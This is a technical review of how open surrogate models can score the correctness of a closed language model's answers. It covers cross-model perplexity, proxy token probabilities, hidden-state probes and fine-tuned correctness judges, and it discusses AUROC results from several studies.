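Even just matching the generator's own entropy would be useful with a closed target, because most APIs don't let users compute that entropy. Users can instead rely on verbalized confidence, which Gorbett and Jana did not test, or compare answers. On MMLU, checking whether the verifier chose the same option did about as well as perplexity, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.749 on the 13 pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points. On GSM8K, comparing answers did much better than perplexity (0.898 against 0.623), but it requires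 the verifier to write its own solution.

### When the surrogate is weaker than the target

On MMLU, the gap in accuracy between verifier and generator did not predict how well perplexity worked (correlation 0.11, p = 0.72). The highest AUROC, 0.896, came from Qwen2.5 7B scoring the answers of the similarly sized OLMo. On TriviaQA with the passage, however, perplexity tended to work better when the verifier had a larger lead in accuracy (correlation 0.63, p = 0.03).

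The verifier was the more accurate model in every pair in the main results, and the full results in the appendix contain no pair in which it was clearly weaker. An open surrogate, however, is normally weaker than the closed API model whose answers it scores. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that they did not test this case, and they suspect that the signal degrades as the accuracy gap shrinks or reverses.

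The performance of cross-model perplexity seems to depend on the accuracy gap between the two models. In the five pairs across MMLU and TriviaQA where the models' accuracies were within three points of each other, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.76 for the generator's own entropy. But Llama 3 8B scored OLMo's MMLU answers with an AUROC of 0.822 despite being only about five points more accurate, so the gap isn't the only factor.

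A rough calculation shows what else matters. Suppose a user scores each multiple-choice answer only by whether the surrogate prefers the same option. Because such a score has two values, its AUROC is:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers with agreement − share of wrong answers with agreement)

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B were both right on about 51.5% of the questions, and only GPT-4 was right on about 22%, so Llama 2 agreed with about 70% of GPT-4's right answers. Both were wrong on about 19.5% of the questions, and only GPT-4 was wrong on about 7%. If the two models chose the same wrong option half the time when both were wrong, Llama 2 would have agreed with 37% of GPT-4's wrong answers. The AUROC would then be 0.67, compared with 0.48 if they always chose the same wrong option. A weaker surrogate can therefore still help if its errors differ from the target's.

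### The proxy baseline in SelfCheckGPT

An earlier experiment used open surrogates on a strong closed model, and most of them failed. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had text-davinci-003, then the most advanced OpenAI model available to them, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people. Annotators judged only 27.0% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. The researchers scored the sentences with the token probabilities of a "proxy LLM", their term for a surrogate. Text-davinci-003 still returned token probabilities, so they could compare the proxy's scores with those from the model's own probabilities.

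They measured sentence scores by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which summarizes how many of the flagged sentences belong to the class the user is looking for. Random scores would get an AUC-PR equal to that class's share of the sentences, which is 73.0% for inaccurate sentences and 27.0% for accurate ones. They also averaged the labels over each passage and correlated the averages with the passage scores. A correlation of 100 would mean perfect agreement with the annotators, and a negative one means the score tended to fall as the annotators' average rose.

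| Score | AUC-PR, inaccurate sentences | AUC-PR, accurate sentences | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | |
| Text-davinci-003's own token probabilities, averaged | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| LLaMA 30B's token probabilities, averaged | 75.4 | 41.3 | 21.7 |
| LLaMA 30B's least probable token | 74.0 | 31.1 | −22.8 |
| LLaMA 30B's entropy, averaged | 80.8 | 43.0 | 33.8 |
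| OPT 30B's token probabilities, averaged | 67.7 | 25.0 | −32.1 |
| Agreement with 20 samples from text-davinci-003 | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

LLaMA 30B and OPT 30B were open models from Meta. LLaMA's probabilities carried some information, though much less than text-davinci-003's own, and OPT's were worse than random. Larger LLaMA models did better, with the correlation rising from −2.7 at 7 billion parameters to 21.7 at 30 billion. OPT's correlation stayed between −30 and −36 at every size. The last row is the researchers' proposed method, in which ChatGPT checks each sentence against other passages sampled from the same target.

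Manakul and colleagues attribute the proxies' failure to differences in how models write. If the target's style is unlike the proxy's, even common words can get a low probability. That would add noise to the scores, but it doesn't fully explain why OPT's correlation was negative, meaning that OPT tended to give lower probabilities to more accurate passages. One possible reason is that accurate biographies contain specific names and dates that are hard to predict, while invented ones rely on stock phrases and repetition.

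### How wording, length and style affect perplexity

Perplexity measures the probability of a particular string, but the user wants the probability that its content is right. Suppose a physician asks whether two medications interact, and they don't. The surrogate gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.28. If the target replies "Yes", the perplexity is 3.6. If it replies "Not to my knowledge", the surrogate might give the four tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and the perplexity is 4.0. The right answer then scores slightly worse than the wrong one, only because the surrogate gave its opening word a low probability.

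Gorbett and Jana recognize this limitation and regard entropy as more robust to it, since entropy doesn't depend on which word the target chose at each position. The 2023 results from Manakul and colleagues fit that view, because entropy beat probability for nearly every proxy they tried. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem, which may partly explain why cross-model perplexity did best on MMLU. On TriviaQA the average perplexity was 97 even when Llama 3 8B and the Qwen2.5 7B verifier were both right. A few extreme values can dominate such an average, but any such values probably came from wording or formatting that the verifier did not expect.

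The effect of one unlikely token on perplexity depends on the answer's length, because perplexity averages over tokens. If every other token has a probability of 0.9, one token with a probability of 0.02 raises the perplexity from 1.11 to 7.5 in a two-token answer, but only to 1.34 in a 20-token answer and 1.13 in a 200-token answer. A single wrong number therefore has little effect on the perplexity of a long answer. Adding up the log probabilities without dividing by the length penalizes long answers instead. The 200-token answer with 0.9 everywhere would score worse than the two-token answer with the error.

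Scoring only the important tokens did not improve the average AUROC when Gorbett and Jana tried it on eight GSM8K pairs. The average was 0.663 when the verifier's score covered the whole solution. It was 0.618 when the score covered only the final number, with single pairs ranging from 0.456 to 0.854. The verifier had still read the reasoning before the number, and a wrong number that follows from a wrong step is easy to predict.

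Scoring is also difficult when a closed model hides its reasoning, because the surrogate receives the final answer without the steps that led to it. If the surrogate could not solve the problem itself, it may give a right answer as low a probability as a wrong one.

### Focusing the proxy on names and dates

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, reused the 238 passages and argued that the problem was averaging probability or entropy over every token, not the proxy itself. They still scored the target's text with an open model but changed how they turned its probabilities into a score.

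Their score for a token is its negative log probability plus 2^H, where H is the entropy in bits of the proxy's token distribution. The second term can be read as the number of alternatives the proxy was choosing between, and it equals 50 when the probability is spread evenly over 50 tokens. A sentence's score is the average over its keywords, which are named entities (people, places, dates and so on) and other nouns, so words such as "the" and "and" no longer dilute the errors.

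The second change deals with errors that the text repeats. One passage falsely stated that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics, and later mentioned the same Olympics again. The proxy gave "2012" a low probability the first time and a much higher one the second time, because the earlier claim made the later one predictable. Zhang and colleagues therefore pass part of the penalty forward:

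penalized score = own score + γ × Σ (attention share × penalized score of an earlier keyword)

Attention is the weight the proxy gives to earlier words when predicting the next one, and the attention share is the fraction of it that goes to each earlier keyword. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes the penalty fade over a chain of keywords. Suppose the first "2012" has a score of 6 and the second has a score of 1. If 80% of the second's attention goes to the first and the rest goes to a keyword with a score of 1, then with γ = 0.5 the second's score rises from 1 to 3.5. This step requires the proxy's attention weights, which open models provide.

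The third change corrects the low probabilities that the proxy gives some true facts. After "Caquatto was born in", the true year, 1992, had a low probability because many other continuations were possible, including towns such as West Chester and Coral Springs. Zhang and colleagues inserted the type of the entity, here a date, before the entity. The three most probable next words were then all related to dates, and the probability of "West" dropped to 0.03. They also divided the year's probability by the total for the remaining plausible candidates. If 1992 has a probability of 0.1 and all the plausible dates together have 0.2, its corrected probability is 0.5. A final adjustment raises the probabilities of rare words, which language models tend to underestimate.

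Zhang and colleagues tested 22 proxy models and reported state-of-the-art results on every measure, with text-davinci-003's own probabilities and SelfCheckGPT as baselines. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, their method needed no extra samples from the target. The result suggests that the plain proxy failed partly because its probabilities reflected style and topic as well as facts, and that a user can correct for some of this. But the main test covered only biographies written by a single pre-2025 model. The corrections are also designed for text with many names and dates, and would probably help less with a mathematical argument.

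Later work partly supports this conclusion. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested how well five uncertainty-based methods identified individual false entities in a text, using 17 language models. Methods that relied only on separate token probabilities flagged too many true entities. Methods that took context into account, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, did better overall, and the choice of method mattered more than the size or family of the model. Even so, *HalluEntity* found that the methods struggled to locate false content and raised concerns about their reliability. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) still recommends computing the entropy of a closed model's answer with an open model to save money. The evidence from 2023 suggests that this entropy is not very useful when averaged over a long text.

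### Asking the surrogate whether the answer is correct

A user can avoid the problem of wording by asking the surrogate directly whether the answer is correct. Gorbett and Jana showed the verifier the question and the generator's answer, asked "Is the proposed answer correct? Yes or No", and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This also takes one forward pass, but untrained verifiers did little better than chance. Their average AUROC was 0.518 on MMLU, 0.510 on TriviaQA with the passage and 0.526 on TriviaQA without it.

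On GSM8K, the paper gives two conflicting sets of results. Eight pairs of models appear in both, and the score's average AUROC on them is 0.625 in one set and 0.463 in the other, which is weak at best. The generators' accuracies also differ slightly between the two sets, so the results may come from separate runs.

On MMLU, the same verifiers gave an AUROC of 0.749 with perplexity, so they had information about the right option that the yes/no question did not bring out. Gorbett and Jana explain the mathematics results by saying that a model that can't reliably solve a problem can't reliably judge a solution. That can't fully explain the MMLU results, because the best verifier answered 72% of the questions correctly.

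Larger or more specialized judges have not clearly solved the problem. On the 1,953 answers in Hayes and colleagues' test, an untrained language model acting as judge had an AUROC of 0.532, below the 0.566 they got from response length alone. They also tried Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of possible answers. Its AUROC was 0.666 on 1,718 text-only answers, compared with 0.868 for their own fine-tuned judge. Jev did best on short factual questions and worst on multi-step reasoning. It also returned different scores for identical requests, which moved its AUROC by about 0.02 from run to run.

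Zhao and colleagues' result for Qwen3-32B suggests that a user who tries an untrained judge should, where possible, use the token probability of its verdict rather than ask it for a number.

### Sampling answers from a stand-in model

The remaining variant treats agreement among several of the surrogate's answers as a sign that the target is right. Like the 2023 method, it ignores the target's answer. In the test by Hayes and colleagues, its AUROC was slightly below 0.5. With 1,376 answers, about half of them right, the standard error would be about 0.016, so this is at most weak evidence that the score was worse than guessing, and no sign that it was better. Its Brier score was 0.340, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have given.

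In Gorbett and Jana's experiment, semantic entropy from ten of the answering model's own samples did better than cross-model perplexity on GSM8K (average AUROC 0.728) and on TriviaQA without the passage (0.804), but worse on MMLU (0.611 against 0.749). A second model should help when the first repeats the same error in every sample, and *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that, in those cases, models' answers disagree more when the answer is wrong. On the hard benchmarks of Hayes and colleagues, where sampling the answering model also failed, drawing more samples did not help. A user who can afford repeated sampling should therefore sample the target rather than a small surrogate, and check on labeled answers whether agreement among the samples predicts correctness.

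## Training a probe on the surrogate's hidden states

A probe on the surrogate's hidden states can use information that is missing from the surrogate's token probabilities and its answer to a yes/no question. Training the probe requires correctness labels, so the user has to grade a sample of the target's answers before scoring new ones.

### The procedure

To build a probe for a closed model, a user takes these steps:

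1. Collect questions with known answers, as similar as possible to the ones people will actually ask.
2. Send each question to the target model and save its answer.
3. Grade the answers, recording 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Run the text through an open surrogate. The text is either the question alone or the question followed by the target's answer. This takes one forward pass.
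5. Save the surrogate's hidden states at one layer, keeping the last token's vector or averaging the vectors of all the tokens.
6. Train a classifier on most of the questions to predict the label from the vector, and measure its AUROC on the rest.

To score a new answer, the user runs the new text through the surrogate and applies the classifier to the resulting vector. The usual classifier is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector *h* by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum to a probability:

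probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

If the vector were (2, −1), the weights (0.8, 0.5) and the constant −0.3, the sum would be 0.8 and the probability 0.69. Real vectors are much longer. Each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers, for example, produces 4,096 numbers per token. When there are fewer labeled answers than numbers in the vector, some set of weights will almost always separate the right training answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. A good fit to the training answers therefore doesn't show that the probe will work on new questions, and the user needs to limit the size of the weights or stop the training early. If the user sampled several answers to a question, those answers should all go in the training set or all in the test set.

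*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probe designs on seven question sets and five open models. The probes used the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so the results are only a guide to probing a surrogate. Two simple inputs, the last token's vector and the average over tokens, both did well, and combining all layers did not always help. More complex classifiers gained little on hidden states and generally did worse on new datasets. The probes became useful with about 128 to 256 labeled answers and improved only modestly with more.

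A probe for a strong closed model may need more than 256 labels, because it needs examples of errors. If the model gets 95% of its answers right, 256 labels include only about 13 errors. Choosing harder questions gives more errors but makes the training questions less like the real ones.

Srey and colleagues got the best probes when another language model graded the training answers, and worse ones when they used word overlap with the reference answer. Word overlap can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. If the reference answer is "John Quincy Adams", the wrong answer "John Adams" shares two of its three words and could easily pass, while the correct answer "the sixth US president" shares none and fails.

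Papers differ on which layer to use. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared the middle and last layers, while *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) attached its probes 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 30 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B. A user can try several layers, but should choose between them using questions that are not in the test set.

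The text also has to keep the format used in training. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a logistic regression on the hidden states of an "observer", a surrogate that reads retrieved passages, a question and a finished response. One such probe can score responses from any model, but the user has to keep the template and numerical precision from training, and the probes are untested on compressed versions of the observer. The setup also cuts off inputs after 4,096 tokens. Since the response comes last, long passages can leave no room for some or all of it.

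### Probes that receive only the question

Like the surrogate's confidence in its own answer, a question-only probe can't assess a particular answer. The most it can estimate is the target's average chance of being right on the question:

question-only score = Σ (chance that the target gives answer *y*) × (chance that *y* is right)

Suppose a physician asks whether two medications interact. They don't, and the target model says so in four out of five attempts. A probe that receives only the question would ideally give all five replies a score of 0.8, including the wrong one. A probe that also receives the answer could score the correct replies near 1 and the wrong one near 0. Liu and colleagues define the task so that the score should depend on the particular response as well as the prompt.

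The probe can infer a question's topic and some of its difficulty from the question alone. Because the labels come from the target, the probe can also learn where the target is weak, for example on drug interactions or obscure sports results. The surrogate's confidence in its own answer is not based on the target's past performance.

Lucky guesses can lower a probe's AUROC because the probe cannot predict them. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, the target knows the answer to 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the probe can only distinguish easy questions from hard ones. If the target is always wrong when it doesn't know the answer, 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones are to easy questions, so the AUROC is 0.90. If it instead guesses among four answer options, it is right on a quarter of the questions it doesn't know. Its accuracy rises to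 92.5% on easy questions and 32.5% on hard ones, and the same probe's AUROC falls to 0.82.

### Predicting a strong model's errors from a weak one

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* that smaller, weaker models could predict with high accuracy whether a frontier model would answer a query correctly. The same four researchers reached a more cautious conclusion after a wider test in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used six benchmarks, fifteen open surrogates and two stronger target models treated as black boxes. Each surrogate received only the question, and a lightweight probe on its vectors predicted whether the target would answer correctly.

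With Llama 3 8B as the surrogate, the probe had an AUROC of 83.4% on TriviaQA and 64.3% on MMLU. Answering only when the score was high enough raised the target's accuracy on the accepted questions by up to 17.9%. The results were robust to changes in how the target generated its answers, the balance of right and wrong labels, and the method of combining token vectors. A larger surrogate was not reliably better, because performance depended more on how well the surrogate's vectors matched the target's pattern of errors.

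The gap between TriviaQA and MMLU is expected for a score computed only from the question. A trivia question about an obscure person looks obscure, so its wording helps predict whether a model will know the answer. MMLU questions are multiple choice, so a model can guess correctly, and their difficulty often depends on reasoning that the wording doesn't reveal. The signal was also weaker on SuperGPQA, which requires more reasoning.

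The probe's AUROC of 64.3% on MMLU is no better than the 65.7% that Llama 2's confidence in its own answers achieved for GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment, without any training on labels. The models and questions differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that labels help much on exam questions when the probe doesn't use the answer.

The probes also transferred poorly between datasets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that they are best used on the kind of questions they were trained on, where they remove the need to sample the target repeatedly. A hospital should not expect a probe trained on trivia questions to work on questions about medications.

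### How much comes from topic and wording

Question-only probes might work mainly by recognizing the topic. One check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained only on word counts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) gives results for both on three sets of mathematics problems. The probes used the hidden states of the model that was about to answer, and the word-count baseline used TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over five samples was right.

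| Problems | Word counts | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.761 | 0.845 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 0.568 | 0.784 |
| AIME (a harder competition) | 0.840 | 0.765 |

On MATH, word counts alone achieved about three quarters of the probe's gain over guessing. MATH covers several subjects at different levels of difficulty, so a problem's vocabulary is a good clue to its difficulty. GSM8K problems all use similar everyday language, and the hidden states added much more there. Word counts beat the probe on AIME, but the results were unstable. When the model always chose its most probable token instead of sampling, the two scores were 0.741 and 0.753. Each AIME exam has only 15 problems, so the test set was probably small.

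These probes had the advantage of using the answering model's own hidden states. A probe trained on a surrogate doesn't, so it might rely even more on topic. A word-count classifier takes almost no compute to train, so a user who has already collected labels should train one on the same data. If the surrogate's probe doesn't outperform this classifier, the surrogate isn't adding anything.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) included similar checks when it used a small model to predict how uncertain a larger one would be about its next token. The two models' entropies were heavily correlated, so the small model's entropy was a good predictor without any training. The trained classifiers had to beat that baseline and another that received only the small model's initial vector for the preceding token. Next-token entropy also reflects the choice of wording,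 but the result suggests that a small model shares some of a larger one's uncertainty.

Some question-only probes work beyond the topics in their training data. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) trained linear probes on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using each model's own hidden states after it had read a question and before it wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on varied other sets of knowledge questions, and did better than the confidence the models stated in advance. When a model replied "I don't know", its probe score tended to be low. The probes did worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

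This seems to conflict with the poor transfer that Zhu and colleagues found, possibly because a model's hidden states carry a general signal of what that model knows, which a different model cannot supply. However, *Generalized Correctness Models* found no consistent advantage of this kind. The two probe studies also used different models and datasets, which could explain the difference.

### Probes that also read the answer

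Liu and colleagues tested a surrogate, which they call the "tool LLM", that receives both the question and the answer. They used it to score three open models as if they were closed. Gemma-7B was the surrogate for LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and LLaMA2-7B was the surrogate for Gemma-7B. The features included hidden states at the last token of the answer and the entropy of the token probabilities. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, instead of logistic regression.

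The experiments used TriviaQA; CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage; and WMT-14, a translation benchmark. An answer or translation counted as right if its overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. The table compares the surrogate's AUROC with those of the target's semantic entropy, the best of six scores that needed no training, and the same supervised method applied to the target's own hidden states.

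| Dataset | Target | Semantic entropy | Best untrained score | Surrogate's hidden states | Target's own hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma-7B | 0.847 | 0.862 | 0.879 | 0.882 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.678 | 0.773 | 0.925 | 0.897 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.843 | 0.874 |
| CoQA | Gemma-7B | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.762 |
| CoQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.541 | 0.603 | 0.848 | 0.807 |
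| CoQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.684 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.769 |
| WMT-14 | Gemma-7B | 0.572 | 0.811 | 0.863 | 0.855 |
| WMT-14 | LLaMA2-7B | 0.513 | 0.712 | 0.792 | 0.779 |
| WMT-14 | LLaMA3-8B | 0.510 | 0.729 | 0.700 | 0.745 |

Averaged over the nine rows, the probe on the surrogate's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.815, and the probe on the target's own hidden states had 0.819. So with labels for training, losing access to the target's internals lowered AUROC very little. Four of the six untrained scores use the target's token probabilities, which many APIs no longer return. Of the other two, semantic entropy had a lower AUROC than the surrogate probe in every row, and stated confidence never rose above 0.60.

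Some of the surrogate's lead may come from how LLaMA2-7B wrote its answers. On CoQA, the best untrained score was at most 0.603 for this model but above 0.71 for the other two targets. Yet the surrogate reached 0.848, its best result on that dataset. Perhaps LLaMA2 often wrote badly formatted or rambling answers, which word-overlap grading marks wrong and a probe can easily detect. The probe would then detect poor formatting as well as errors, and would gain less on a closed model that formats its answers well. For LLaMA3-8B, the newest of the three, the surrogate scored below the best untrained score on two of the three datasets.

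In an earlier version of the paper, the surrogate's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.964 for Gemma's answers and 0.856 for LLaMA2's, compared with 0.879 and 0.925 in the revised version. The untrained scores changed too, so the researchers may have changed the prompts or the test data. Differences of a few hundredths between methods therefore mean little. The earlier version also includes MMLU results, where the surrogate's AUROC was 0.765 for Gemma and 0.732 for LLaMA2, slightly higher than that of the models' own probabilities. Both are well above the 64.3% of Zhu and colleagues' question-only probe, as one would expect if reading the chosen option helps, but they are for different and much weaker target models.

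The main gap in this evidence is that the surrogates were about as capable as their targets, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the target has far more knowledge than the surrogate.

### Long answers written by another model

A single score is not very informative for a long answer that contains twenty correct facts and one invented date. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score every token, so that a user can see which part of the text is suspect. They looked for hallucinated entities, which are made-up names, dates, citations and similar details.

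To get labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in the training texts and mark it as supported or not. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in text based on Wikipedia, Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged.

The probe computes a probability for each token, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so a probe trained to flag all of the words would learn from misleading examples. Obeso and colleagues start by training on every token and gradually shift to the highest-scoring token in each entity. The probe then learns to give at least one token a high score in a fabricated entity and every token a low score in a supported one.

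Linear probes tested on long factual answers from their own models had an AUC of 0.854 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.867 for Llama 3.3 70B. Entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy had AUCs of at most 0.76. Training LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe) along with the probes raised their AUCs to 0.894 and 0.905.

The relevant test for closed models is how well a detector works on text written by another model. Obeso and colleagues ran this test with the LoRA version of their detector on five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each detector's AUC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's text. They conclude that the detectors mostly learned features of factuality that don't depend on which model wrote the text. A detector based on Mistral Small 24B also did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's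 text or Llama 3.1 8B's, with differences within 0.02.

If this held for closed targets, a user could train a detector on the labeled text from open models that Obeso and colleagues released, without labeling any of the target's answers. But none of the five models was closed. Larger detectors did better, and every detector did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state true facts that a smaller detector doesn't know and so can't distinguish from invented ones. The most capable closed models probably know more than any surrogate a user can run, which would cause false alarms on the obscure facts that a user might want to check.

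False alarms are frequent even under good conditions. The LoRA detector for Llama 3.3 70B found 72% of the fabricated entities in its own model's long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them fabricated, it would flag about 14 of the fabricated entities and 8 of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. Their method also isn't designed to catch false connections between real entities, such as crediting a discovery to the wrong scientist.

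The type of training text also matters. Linear probes trained only on short trivia answers were about 0.10 behind on long answers, and adding more short examples did not help. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on trivia. If the target model writes reports, the probe therefore needs labeled reports for training, and these cost far more to grade than trivia answers.

LoRA adapters are better suited to a surrogate than to the model that generates the answer. Changing the generating model's weights can change its answers, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for such changes, but the penalty slightly reduced detection performance. A surrogate doesn't need the penalty because nobody uses the text it would generate.

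## Fine-tuning an open model to judge the target's answers

The fourth method changes the surrogate itself, whereas training a probe leaves it unchanged. A developer collects the target's answers, grades them, and fine-tunes an open model to predict the grades. The result is a correctness model, or judge.

Each training example has three parts: a question, the target's answer and a correctness label. The developer puts the question and answer into a fixed prompt that ends by asking whether the answer is correct, and the model has to reply with a single token, such as "yes" or "no". Like any language model, it computes a number called a logit for each possible token, and the score compares the two logits that matter:

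score = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

If the judge's logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the score is 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the true label. The loss here is 0.20 if the answer was right and 1.70 if it was wrong. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. If the judge can't distinguish between a hundred answers, of which 70 are right, its average loss on them is lowest when it scores each one 0.70. Training therefore pushes the scores toward the actual probability that an answer is right. Scoring a new answer takes one forward pass.

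Untrained verifiers can answer the same yes/no question, but they did little better than chance on MMLU and TriviaQA in Gorbett and Jana's tests.

### One judge for each target

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version of this method, APRICOT, in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*. They fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, a small model suited to classifying text, on about 12,000 questions and the target's answers to them. The judge outputs a confidence directly instead of a "yes" or "no" token. They trained a separate judge for each combination of target and question set. The targets were GPT-3.5 and Vicuna v1.5 7B, an open model based on Llama 2, and the question sets were TriviaQA and CoQA.

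They tried two kinds of training label. The first was the answer's own grade, right or wrong. The second was the target's accuracy on a cluster of at least three similar questions, which they grouped using an embedding model that turns each question into a vector. If the target got two of three questions about US presidents right, all three answers got the label 0.67, including the wrong one. An answer's own grade makes up a third of its label in a cluster of three, but only a fiftieth in a cluster of fifty. Cluster labels therefore mostly teach the judge which kinds of question the target tends to get wrong.

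The table shows the AUROC for each method. Where Ulmer and colleagues tested several versions of a baseline, it shows the best one.

| Target | Question set | Target's accuracy | Verbalized confidence | Target's token probabilities | Judge, right/wrong labels | Judge, cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 85% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | CoQA | 55% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
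| Vicuna 7B | TriviaQA | 58% | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 7B | CoQA | 44% | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The judge with cluster labels beat verbalized confidence in every row, by 0.09 to 0.27. It also beat the target's own token probabilities, but only narrowly on TriviaQA. Its lead there for GPT-3.5 was 0.03, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.02.

Verbalized confidence sometimes had a lower calibration error than the judge, but some of those figures can't be right. For example, Vicuna's verbalized confidence on CoQA has an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.45, but a perfectly calibrated score *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25.

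Ulmer and colleagues also trained judges that received only the question. These judges did fairly well, which suggests that a judge partly learns how hard each type of question is for the target. Adding the answer improved the results, and adding the target's step-by-step reasoning improved them further. APRICOT's main drawback is that each new target needs thousands of graded answers and a new judge.

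### One judge for many targets

One judge can serve several models if it is trained on answers from all of them. *Generalized Correctness Models* (ICML 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight open models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt contained the name of the model that wrote the answer, followed by the question and the full response, and the judge had to reply "yes" or "no". For comparison, the paper also trained a separate Qwen3-8B judge for each target on close to 10,000 of that target's answers.

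They tested the judges on MMLU, TriviaQA and Spider, a benchmark where the model turns a question into a database query. On Spider they pooled six targets instead of eight. On MMLU the targets wrote free-form responses averaging 198 tokens instead of single letters.

| Question set | Target | In the pooled training data? | AUROC, judge trained on this target only | AUROC, pooled judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
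| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 27B | yes | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| MMLU | Average of all eight | yes | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| TriviaQA | Average of all eight | yes | 0.869 | 0.901 |
| Spider | Qwen2.5 7B | yes | 0.838 | 0.891 |
| Spider | Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 0.901 | 0.929 |
| MMLU | Phi-3-mini | no | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| MMLU | Qwen3-32B | no | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The pooled judge was better for every target on MMLU and TriviaQA. For Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, it beat a judge trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded answers, even though it wasn't trained on any of them. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, it only matched the dedicated judge and was slightly ahead of the model's own yes/no probability (0.861).

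Some of the pooled judge's advantage comes from more training, since it had about eight times the data and training steps of each separate judge. When the researchers trained both kinds of judge until results on validation data stopped improving, the separate judge for Llama 3.1 8B rose to 0.894 and the pooled judge to 0.912, which narrowed the gap from 0.033 to 0.018. A developer who cares about only one target could therefore get a good part of the benefit by training a separate judge for longer.

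A user who can't fine-tune a model can put graded examples into the prompt instead. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B the five graded answers most similar to the new one and asked it to state the probability that the new answer was correct. The examples raised its AUROC from 0.833 to 0.862 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers and from 0.725 to 0.796 on Gemma 3 27B's. The smaller Qwen3-8B got worse with the examples. This method takes about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.125 for the fine-tuned judge.

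This experiment supports pooling as a training method. But all the targets were open models, and the strongest of them are well behind current closed ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well an 8-billion-parameter judge can assess a much stronger model.

### What the judge gains from the answer

The same researchers measured how much of the judge's AUROC came from the question and how much from the answer. They trained judges on the question alone, on the question with only the letter of the chosen option, and on the question with the full response. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU questions.

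| Input to the judge | AUROC, judge trained on this target only | AUROC, pooled judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The pooled judge achieved 0.281 of its 0.390 gain over guessing, or 72%, without receiving any answer, so most of its ability on MMLU came from estimating how hard the question was. Receiving the answer letter added 0.071, because the judge could compare it with what Qwen3-8B had learned about the subject. The rest of the response added 0.038. The researchers attribute this gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4", but the judge may also have detected mistakes in the response's reasoning.

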